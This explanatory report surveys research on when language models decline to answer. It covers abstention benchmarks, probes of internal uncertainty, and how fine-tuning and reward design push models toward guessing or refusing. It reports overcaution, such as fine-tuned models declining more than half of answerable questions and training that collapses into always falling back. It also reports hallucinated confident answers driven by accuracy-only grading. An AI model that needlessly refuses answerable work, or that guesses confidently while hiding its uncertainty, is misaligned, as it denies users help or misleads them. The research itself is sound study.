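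The researchers tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. Without access to the wiki, the models correctly abstained on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. This rose to 56.4% when a search supplied five passages with each question. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, 97.3% instead of 90.6%, so models can correctly abstain more often without needlessly refusing more often.

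Some of the gain was lost when models could request two more rounds of searching. Correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B searched once and correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it found a page about the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same.

Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining. Without the wiki, turning reasoning on lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average, and more than half of the lost abstentions became denials of the question's premise. With the wiki, reasoning helped the six Qwen3 models and hurt the other seven on average. Thakur and colleagues report that their findings about reasoning change if premise denials count as abstentions, so the apparent harm from reasoning depends partly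 on the scoring.

### The cost of needless refusals

Recall means little without the share of answerable questions that the model declines, because a model that declined every question would have perfect recall. Thakur and colleagues measured both. They also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain (two called Trust-Align and one called Abstain-R1). All the models in the table received five passages from the wiki with each question.

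| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answerable questions declined | Accuracy on all answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B (reasoning on) | 15.6% | 0.1% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning off) | 83.3% | 4.3% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning off) | 87.7% | 21.3% | 56.8% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 44.9% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 22.7% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 24.5% |

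Trust-Align 7B has the highest recall of the models here, but the Trust-Align models declined more than half of the questions they could have answered from the wiki or from memory. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the models along the existing trade-off between the two kinds of mistake and did not improve it.

Random refusals could account for about two-thirds of Trust-Align 3B's gain in recall. Before fine-tuning, the underlying model declined 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Suppose it had attempted every answerable question, and someone then replaced 56.4% of its replies, chosen at random, with "I don't know". It would decline 35.7% + 0.564 × 64.3% = 72% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 89.3% for Trust-Align.

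Abstain-R1 is a more favourable case. With its own prompt, the original model already declined 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and 24.1% of the answerable ones. Fine-tuning raised the first figure by 12 points and the second by less than 3. This looks like a real improvement for a small model, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash did at least as well on both measures. One reason Trust-Align did badly is that its developers trained it to abstain whenever the supplied documents lack the answer, whereas this benchmark also accepts answers from memory.

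Needless refusals matter more when unanswerable questions are rare. If 10 questions in 1,000 could not be answered, Trust-Align 3B would correctly decline about 9 of them, but it would also decline 558 of the 990 that could be answered. Gemma 4 31B would decline about 8 of the unanswerable questions and 43 of the answerable ones. Most users would prefer Gemma, although many more refusals might be justified in a system for prescribing drugs than in a game guide.

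### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Other benchmarks contain only questions that have answers, but penalise guessing. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025), has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so answering scores better than declining only when p is above 50%.

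Scores have risen quickly. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro leading at 13. Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 33 by April 2026, and by September it had GPT-6 Astra in the lead with 44. In its latest results, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The benchmark changed slightly in between, and Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46, so small differences across dates mean little.

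The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a right one. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* (2026) reported a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, then the most accurate model. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with the published index and accuracy, these rates imply roughly the following results per 100 questions.

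| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56 | 2 | 42 | 54 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon gave about the same number of right answers, but Gemini made far fewer mistakes. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than either but still scored below Gemini. Gemini declined the other 42 questions. It might have answered some of them correctly, but these figures do not show how many.

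A model can also easily achieve a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It probably declined nearly every question.

Blake (2026) reports in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* that factual errors on OpenAI's internal tests fell from 53.6% to 16.7% with GPT-6.1 Terra. These error rates are hard to interpret without knowing what share of questions the model declined.

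Results can also be much worse in longer conversations. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, tests models in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and 30% with it. HalluHard also counts a claim as a hallucination if the model cites a real source that does not support it, so these rates are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience.

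### Recognising a familiar type of question

Once developers train models on questions like those in a benchmark, a high score may show only that the models recognise that type of question. All of AbstentionBench is public, and the training data for Tülu included examples from one of the benchmark's sources. Researchers also use AbstentionBench to evaluate new ways of training models to abstain, as in *TIAR* (2026). Kirichenko and colleagues warn that reuse could inflate scores over time.

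A model could learn, for instance, to ask for more information whenever a maths problem contains no numbers. This would help with questions that look like the benchmark's, but not with a long, detailed problem that lacks one necessary number.

The format of a question may affect how often models decline it. When the researchers made questions unanswerable by deleting context, Llama 3.1 8B declined 91% of the open-ended maths questions, but only 70% of the multiple-choice maths questions and 53% of the multiple-choice science questions. A list of four options implies that one of them is right, which could explain some of the gap, though the sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

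Thakur and colleagues took more care to remove such clues. They rejected questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", and checked whether a simple classifier could identify the unanswerable questions from phrasing alone. The classifier's AUROC was 0.57, close to chance. They also began each question with a short scene about familiar parts of the game, such as riding a horse towards a fence. When they tested ten models without these scenes, correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, so leaving them out of the benchmark would have made the models look better.

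*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters would follow an instruction stating how confident they had to be before answering. A model that followed the instruction would decline more often as the required confidence rose. Adding one line to the prompt increased abstention but did not make the models follow the stated threshold. The measured abstention rate also depended heavily on how abstention was defined. For one model, a grader classified 20% of replies as abstentions, but only 1% of replies explicitly declared one.

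The question about the dog's medicine could serve as a stricter test. Researchers could ask it with and without the dog's weight, in many wordings, and give credit only when a model answers if the weight is given and asks for it if it is missing. A model that had only learned to decline dosing questions would fail when the weight is given.

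## Do internal states register unfamiliarity that answers hide?

If an owner asks for a dog's drug dose without giving its weight, a model that assumes 20 kg and calculates a dose shows no doubt in its answer. But its activations may still differ from those it produces when the owner gives the weight. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model computes its hidden states (the activations it carries from layer to layer), converts the last of them into token probabilities, and then picks words. Each stage depends on the one before, so it can lose information about uncertainty but can't add any. In one of the paper's examples, a small model's sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result, although its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

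It is therefore unsurprising that hidden states contain information missing from the answer. It is harder to establish how much of this information there is, whether it concerns unfamiliarity, and whether the model uses it.

### How a probe works

Researchers usually look for this information with a probe. To train one, they

1. give the model a few thousand questions and mark its answers right or wrong,
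2. record the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last word of the question or of the answer,
3. fit a small classifier that predicts the marks from the activations, and
4. test it on questions that they kept out of the training.

The model itself does not change, unlike in the P(IK) experiments, where Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model to predict its own success. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum to a probability:

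p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. With two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 1, and a constant of −0.5, the sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the probe converts to an 82% chance that the answer is right. Real hidden states have thousands of activations.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts correctness, but not what that information is about. For example, if long questions are harder and the activations reflect length, a probe can predict mistakes from length alone. A successful probe also doesn't show that later layers use the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

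### Signals for missing knowledge

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A model that is unsure of the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks a fact, so its uncertainty is epistemic. Uncertainty after "Vänern is" is aleatoric, because many continuations are reasonable and more knowledge wouldn't narrow them to one.

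Nobody has labelled ordinary text for this distinction, so the researchers used a larger model to approximate the labels. They found places in the text where a small model was unsure of the next word. They labelled its uncertainty epistemic if the large model was sure of the word, and aleatoric if the large model was also unsure. They then trained probes on the small model's activations to predict the labels. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes trained only on Wikipedia articles.

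| Test text | LLaMA 7B, labels from LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The small model's own token probabilities could not do this. The researchers compared only words for which the model had roughly equal uncertainty, and within that range its degree of uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.54 for LLaMA. They also balanced the two groups by the preceding word, so that the probe could not succeed by relying on cues such as a full stop, which almost any word can follow.

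These figures somewhat overstate the probes' accuracy because they exclude borderline words. With those included, accuracy for LLaMA fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The large model also has gaps in its knowledge, so a fact that neither model knows would count as aleatoric. The words labelled epistemic were often dates, names and technical terms, so a probe could partly succeed by recognising that a specific fact should come next. That is useful, but it is not the same as recognising an unfamiliar subject.

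Ferrando and colleagues studied unfamiliarity more directly in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active when the model could recall facts about a named athlete, film, city or song, and others when it could not. Switching on the "unknown" features could make a chat model refuse questions about things it knew, and switching on the "known" features could make it invent details about things it didn't. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the features existed before the model was trained to refuse.

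Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how such features affect an answer in one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. When a user asks a question, features that favour a "can't answer" reply are active by default.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities.
3. Those features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies that Jordan plays basketball.
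4. An invented name, Michael Batkin, doesn't activate the known-entity features strongly enough, so the default remains and the model declines.

When the researchers activated the known-entity features artificially, the model named a sport for Batkin as well. The circuit can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper by other people. Plausibly, it recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the default even though it did not know his papers. A familiar name is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the answer. A familiar drug name might likewise suppress the default even when the dog's weight is missing.

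### Doubt that does not reach the wording

A model might have an internal signal of unfamiliarity but never have learned to put it into words. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied this by training a small language model from scratch only on Classical Chinese, the written language of Chinese literature until the early 20th century. They didn't fine-tune it to answer questions or admit ignorance, so its behaviour came entirely from learning to predict text.

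They gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented events, and 92 that added an invented act to a real event. In one of the mixed descriptions, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and then presents the art of flying. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 31 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 31 equally likely tokens. Average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones.

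They then sampled the model's continuations and counted expressions such as "not known" and "never heard of". These appeared in 8.3% of replies to familiar questions but only 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar ones. In Classical Chinese, officials often begin with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. The model had apparently learned when people write this formula, which has little to do with whether they know the answer.

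The researchers call the difference in hedging suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. The lack of appropriate hedging has broader support, because they also tested seven other English and Japanese models and none of the eight expressed more uncertainty where it was warranted. Perplexity separated real from invented history in six of the eight, but not in the two smallest Japanese models.

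However, perplexity comes from the model's token probabilities, so this experiment shows that uncertainty is missing from the wording, not that it is hidden inside the network. Perplexity also reflects unusual wording. A sentence in which a poet demonstrates flight is surprising even to a reader who has never heard of him. Perplexity is also far from fully separating invented events from real ones. Given the spread that Chen and colleagues report, an invented event would have higher perplexity than a real one about 77% of the time if both groups followed bell curves.

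*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found a similar gap in five open models trained to follow instructions. After the models had answered, the probes' AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence by 0.10 on factual recall, 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on mathematics. Their ECE was lower by 0.17, 0.18 and 0.06 respectively.

The gains in AUROC are better evidence than the calibration figures that activations contain information the models do not state. The probes were trained on marked answers to similar questions, while the models stated their confidence without any such correction. Adjusting the stated confidence to match observed accuracy might have closed much of the calibration gap without improving how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, which is what AUROC measures.

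### Testing whether the model uses the signal

Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma 3 27B abstained by pushing its activations towards high or low confidence. The strength of this evidence depends on how they chose the direction of the push.

They began with questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the direction would not just separate right from wrong answers. For each question, they subtracted the probability of the option to abstain from the probability of the best answer. They chose 25 questions with a large difference and 25 with a small one, and balanced the positions of the chosen answers. The direction was the average activation in the first group minus the average in the second. While the model answered other questions, they added this direction to its activations or subtracted it, by up to 6% of the activations' usual size.

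The intervention shows that the direction affects abstention, but the direction may represent more than confidence. The model gave abstaining an average probability of 0.12 on the high-margin questions and 0.27 on the low-margin ones, so pushing along the direction could have changed the model's preference for answering as well as its confidence. In a further analysis, Kumaran and colleagues attributed most of the effect to probability moving from abstaining to the answers, and less to a change in the rule for abstaining. But a model that gives abstaining a lower probability will almost inevitably abstain less often, so this analysis does not fully separate the two explanations.

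Other evidence makes confidence the more likely explanation. The researchers modelled the decision to abstain as

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty))

If β₀ is 4, β_C is −10 and difficulty has no effect, the model would abstain 88% of the time at a confidence of 0.2, half the time at 0.4 and 12% of the time at 0.6. Fitting the equation to real decisions shows where a model's threshold lies and how sharply the model applies it. The researchers also added rival explanations to the equation, including how easily someone could look up the answer and what the question was about. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as these factors did.

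The models needed no special training to act on their confidence in this way. But all the questions came from one factual dataset, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models' confidence stays accurate on questions unlike any they have seen.

A signal that researchers can read may also be of little use for changing the model's behaviour. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes that could predict whether a small reasoning model would get a logic problem right. He then tried to improve the model's answers by pushing its activations along directions taken from probes, and by giving it more computation on problems that a probe marked as hard. None of these attempts worked. They may have been the wrong interventions, but their failure shows why predicting an outcome from activations does not establish that the model uses those activations.

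### Other explanations for a probe's success

A probe is worth using only if it predicts mistakes better than what anyone can see from outside the model. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared probes with ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. The models had to write the conclusion of a logical argument, and two other language models marked the results. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.947 on kinds of argument they had not been fitted to, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Adding the probe to the features did not improve the predictions. These models usually failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so the mistakes were visible in the answer.

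Before the model had written anything, four features of the question, including its length and the number of premises, predicted success better than any probe did.

The way researchers mark answers can also create a false signal. Kirin found this in his own work on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When he stopped the model after 224 tokens, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct, but when he allowed 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable answers were correct. A probe trained on the first set of marks would partly have learned to predict which solutions were long.

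He also found a flaw in one of his earlier tests. The test was meant to predict, before the model answered, whether it would be correct, so he cut off the text at the line for the final answer. But in 56% of the answers he could read, the reasoning above that line had already stated the correct conclusion, so the probe could have been checking an answer the model had already given.

In a stricter version, he gave his probe only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded cases where the model had already answered. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second set of questions, however, token probabilities combined with simple measures of difficulty did about as well as the probe. The activations seemed to add about 0.05, but the data were also consistent with no improvement.

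Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so question difficulty could not explain the result. The probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. With only 73 pairs, that figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, but it is still clearly better than chance. However, a language model that he trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which means much of the signal was visible in the text. The result has not been confirmed on school mathematics or on a second version of the model.

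Villuri and colleagues looked for a case in which the text could not reveal whether a model's answer was right. They asked models to reply YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, answered YES every time, so its answers contained no information about validity. Yet a probe of its internal states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

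Most of the missing information was in the token probabilities. The model's choice depends on a margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO. Suppose valid conclusions have margins of about 6 and invalid ones about 4. If the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, it will answer YES to both, though a threshold of 5 would separate them. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen3, each limited to answering YES or NO.

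| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the YES–NO margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after correcting the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

For the smallest model, correcting one number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing it four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly because the examples moved the margins back towards zero. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for this model and less than 0.01 for the largest.

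This is a serious problem for claims that models know far more than their output shows, since many such claims compare probes only with the answers. It does not refute them all, because the task was artificial, the models were small, and judging a conclusion is different from noticing an unfamiliar subject. In Ahdritz and colleagues' experiment, the probes did much better than the token probabilities even though both had the same target. Kale's comparison with stated confidence is more open to this criticism because it included neither visible features nor difficulty.

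### One signal or several

If a model had one general signal of uncertainty, a probe that found it on one task should also work on others. How well probes transfer depends on how different the tasks are. Ahdritz and colleagues' probes lost some accuracy between Wikipedia and computer code but remained useful. Ferrando and colleagues found features that worked for several kinds of entity. Kale trained probes to predict, from the question alone, how confident a second probe would be once the model had answered. These probes worked on new sets of questions within factual recall and, less well, within logic and mathematics, but they did substantially worse between those domains.

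One explanation is that mistakes have different causes. A model may get a question about a film wrong because it lacks information about the film, while a model that drops a minus sign may have all the information it needs. A feature for unfamiliar names would help detect the first mistake but not the second. A shared signal could still exist even if a probe fails to transfer. Training gives weight to whatever predicts mistakes in the training questions, which may include clues specific to trivia. Those clues could outweigh a weaker signal that applies everywhere.

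In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by not training on right and wrong answers. They collected words that express doubt and words that express certainty, and sorted them into four groups: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each group, they calculated the direction in the activations that makes the doubting words more likely later and the certain words less likely. Their uncertainty score combines how far the activations point in these directions once the model has finished reasoning and the average uncertainty in its token probabilities.

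The researchers tested three reasoning models on four benchmarks, which covered academic subjects, olympiad mathematics, graduate-level questions and trivia. Their score averaged an AUROC of 0.711. Counting the tokens in a response, on the assumption that longer ones are more often wrong, did almost as well, at 0.686. To control for length, they sorted responses into ten groups of similar length and calculated the AUROC within each. The AUROC for length then fell to 0.524, barely better than chance, while the AUROC for their score fell only to 0.693. Token probabilities alone gave about 0.66, so the directions added about three points.

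Braun and colleagues report that the score also transfers more reliably than methods trained on answers marked right or wrong. This is the best evidence here for a shared signal, because the same method worked across such different benchmarks. However, an AUROC near 0.7 is too low to identify most mistakes without many false alarms.

It is also unclear whether the directions represent the model's own chance of being wrong or doubt as a subject. In one example, a model correctly explains that Shakespeare never specifies whether Hamlet was left-handed, and the activations point towards missing information, even though the model is right to be sure of its answer. When the researchers pushed activations in these directions, models became hesitant even about simple questions. That shows that the directions affect what a model writes, but it would happen under either interpretation.

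The evidence is consistent with a weak signal shared across many tasks and stronger signals that work only on particular kinds of question. Even when a signal carries over to a new setting, the right threshold may change. When Villuri and colleagues changed the wording of their instructions, the margin still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, but a threshold chosen for one wording often worked poorly with another. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model had the same weakness on arithmetic. Reading uncertainty from activations therefore still requires labelled examples from the new setting.

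## What makes a trained language model guess or say it does not know?

A language model can give a confident answer even when its activations contain a signal that the question is unfamiliar. Whether it guesses or declines to answer depends largely on its fine-tuning, especially on how developers handle training questions the model cannot answer.

### One response for everything unfamiliar

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions about where people were born, paired with the correct answers. If a person appeared often in the pretraining text, the model already associates the name with a place, and fine-tuning can build on that. If the person never appeared there, the model can't work out the answer from the question, but it can still reduce its loss by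 learning what answers to such questions usually look like.

The best it can do is to learn one distribution of responses for all the unfamiliar examples, which the researchers call an intelligent "blind guess":

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples

Here P is a probability distribution over responses that does not depend on the question, sᵢ is the target response (or the reward function) for example i, and L is the loss. If 30% of the unfamiliar people were born in London, the blind guess gives London a probability of 30%. If the developer replaces the target answer for every unfamiliar person with "I don't know", the blind guess becomes "I don't know". The hypothesis is that a model learns the blind guess during fine-tuning and gives it when later asked an unfamiliar question.

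Kang also led the 2023 study in which image classifiers drifted towards the optimal constant solution. The blind guess is similar, but it depends only on the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. A developer could therefore change the default by relabelling only those examples.

The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B. To measure how familiar a question was, they gave it to the pretrained model after a few worked examples. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers and called a question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. For the multiple-choice exam MMLU, they called a question unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%.

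They then fine-tuned two models on MMLU. One model's training set had correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The other's had the same even spread for familiar questions, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model with the even training set moved towards 25% for each letter, and the model with the skewed set moved towards 50% each for B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

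On TriviaQA, they compared three ways of labelling the same kind of data:

- With the true answer on every example, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples, it said "I don't know" more and more often.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed without regard to familiarity, it said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

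The last of these is a control. It shows that the "I don't know" labels have to be on questions this particular model can't answer, and that practice at saying the phrase is not enough. A dataset that suits one model may therefore teach another to decline questions it can answer, or to guess at ones it can't.

The same thing happens in reward models, which score a language model's responses during reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a factually correct response and 0 for a false one. Half of the familiar examples were correct and half were false. The unfamiliar examples were all correct in one training set and all false in the other. On unfamiliar test inputs, models trained on the first set tended towards predicting 1 and models trained on the second towards 0, whether or not the response was correct. A reward model that defaults to 1 on unfamiliar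 inputs would give high scores to made-up claims on the subjects where a language model is most likely to make things up.

Kang and colleagues used this to train models that write short biographies and plot summaries. They built a "conservative" reward model from Llama 2 7B's own responses. The reward model started from the same pretrained model, so it lacked the same knowledge. Llama's responses on unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so the reward model learned to give low scores on those subjects. For comparison, they built a standard reward model from GPT-3.5's responses, which could be correct about things Llama did not know. The table shows what share of the facts in the finished models' text were true.

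| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only on example answers described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model called the show a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and much closer to the truth.

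The researchers deliberately drew all the test questions from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, to isolate the effect of novelty relative to pretraining. The questions therefore covered unfamiliar subjects in a familiar format, and the experiments do not show that a model taught to say "I don't know" to trivia would also say it about a contract or a proof. Each model was also fine-tuned for a single task. The account describes entirely unfamiliar questions better than the many that are partly familiar to a model.

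### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whichever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

Declining gets a reward of 0, so the model should answer only if the expected reward for answering, 5p − 3, is above 0. This requires p, its chance of being correct, to be above 60%. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being correct and an expected reward of −1.75, so the model should decline.

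With a reward of −3 for declining, answering has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero, because 5p − 3 is then above −3. A random guess still averages −1.75, but that is now better than the −3 for declining. As expected, models trained with this penalty made more random guesses as questions became less familiar, while models trained with no penalty for declining declined more often.

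Adding the same number to all three rewards, or dividing them all by the same positive number, does not change which response is best. Suppose a right answer earns +2, a wrong one −3 and declining −3. Adding 3 to each and dividing by 5 gives 1, 0 and 0, which is ordinary grading by accuracy. A benchmark that counts only right answers therefore gives the same incentive as penalising "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

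### Grading by accuracy alone

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this incentive is a main reason models keep making things up. Their account starts with pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a standard estimate of the share never seen.

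Post-training could teach the model to decline those questions, but most benchmarks discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still score it below a fair answer with some made-up details.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60 with no mistakes. The other guesses and, on average, scores 70 with 30 mistakes. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the guesser first, and a developer who used it to choose between versions of a model would keep the guesser.

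Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t.

| Scoring | Right | Wrong | Declining | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues, declining penalised | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
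| Kang and colleagues, declining free | 2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

Examiners could then check whether a model declines to answer more often as the threshold rises, without asking it for a numerical confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations. It recommends converting existing benchmarks instead of adding new hallucination benchmarks, which rarely appear on leaderboards.

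The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it describes an ideal test-taker. Vempala, one of the four researchers, called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical" in a talk with the same title. A benchmark can affect a model only if developers train towards it or use it to choose between models, and the argument does not measure how much of today's guessing comes from this. OpenAI concedes in its own summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, though they encourage guessing. Scores have risen rapidly on AA-Omniscience, which does penalise wrong answers. This fits the argument but does not show that the scoring caused the rise.

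*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues that accuracy-only grading favours guessing, but it attributes overconfidence to human feedback that rewards confident wording and to fine-tuning that sharpens a model's probabilities as well. Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment suggests another cause, since training a model on true answers it did not know was enough to make it guess, without any benchmark or reward.

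A better penalty also helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. The open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* likewise ignored the threshold in their prompt. Changing the stakes in a prompt evidently isn't enough for such models, though training them with those stakes might be.

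Finally, the theory's assessment of an answer depends only on the question and response, so it does not cover someone who asks about "phones" but means landlines. The researchers acknowledge this gap. The theory also does not cover the dog owner who leaves out the dog's weight.

### Why rewarding a fallback can fail

If guessing comes from the rewards, a developer could give some reward for declining, but Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that this often goes wrong. They developed a method called GracefulRL to fix it. They give a reward of 1 for success, c for a fallback and 0 for an error, where c is between 0 and 1. A fallback could be saying "I don't know", undoing changes or handing the task over. Attempting the task has a higher expected reward than a fallback when the chance of success is above c, so c is the confidence threshold.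 Kang and colleagues' rewards of +2, −3 and 0 are equivalent to c = 0.6.

The usual training method, policy gradient, samples several attempts at a task and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. It maximises the average reward:

p(success) + c · p(fallback)

Suppose the reward for falling back, c, is 0.4 and an untrained model succeeds 20% of the time. Trying gives an average reward of 0.2, so training pushes the model to fall back. That is the right choice at its current success rate, but if the model stops trying, it no longer learns to succeed.

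By then it is hard to reverse, because the training signal that should correct it weakens as the model falls back more often. Suppose the model chooses between the three outcomes using one score for each. When it falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and errs 1% of the time, raising its score for success by a small amount increases the average reward by only 0.006 times that amount. If success and error each drop to 0.1%, the increase is only 0.0006 times that amount.

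Arora and colleagues saw this collapse in SafeMaze, a game in which a small neural network (not a language model) either solves a maze within 50 steps or walks to an easily reached safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counts as an error. At the start, the network solved about 20% of the mazes. With c = 0.1, ordinary training made it stop using the safe square. With c = 0.2, it kept some successes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value of 0.3 or higher, it always went to the safe square.

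GracefulRL replaces the average reward with logarithms:

(1 − c) · log p(success) + c · log(1 − p(error))

As the probability of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the objective heavily penalises a model that has stopped succeeding. In the example above, the push towards success no longer shrinks as success becomes rarer. It is 0.594 when the model succeeds 1% of the time and 0.599 when it succeeds 0.1% of the time.

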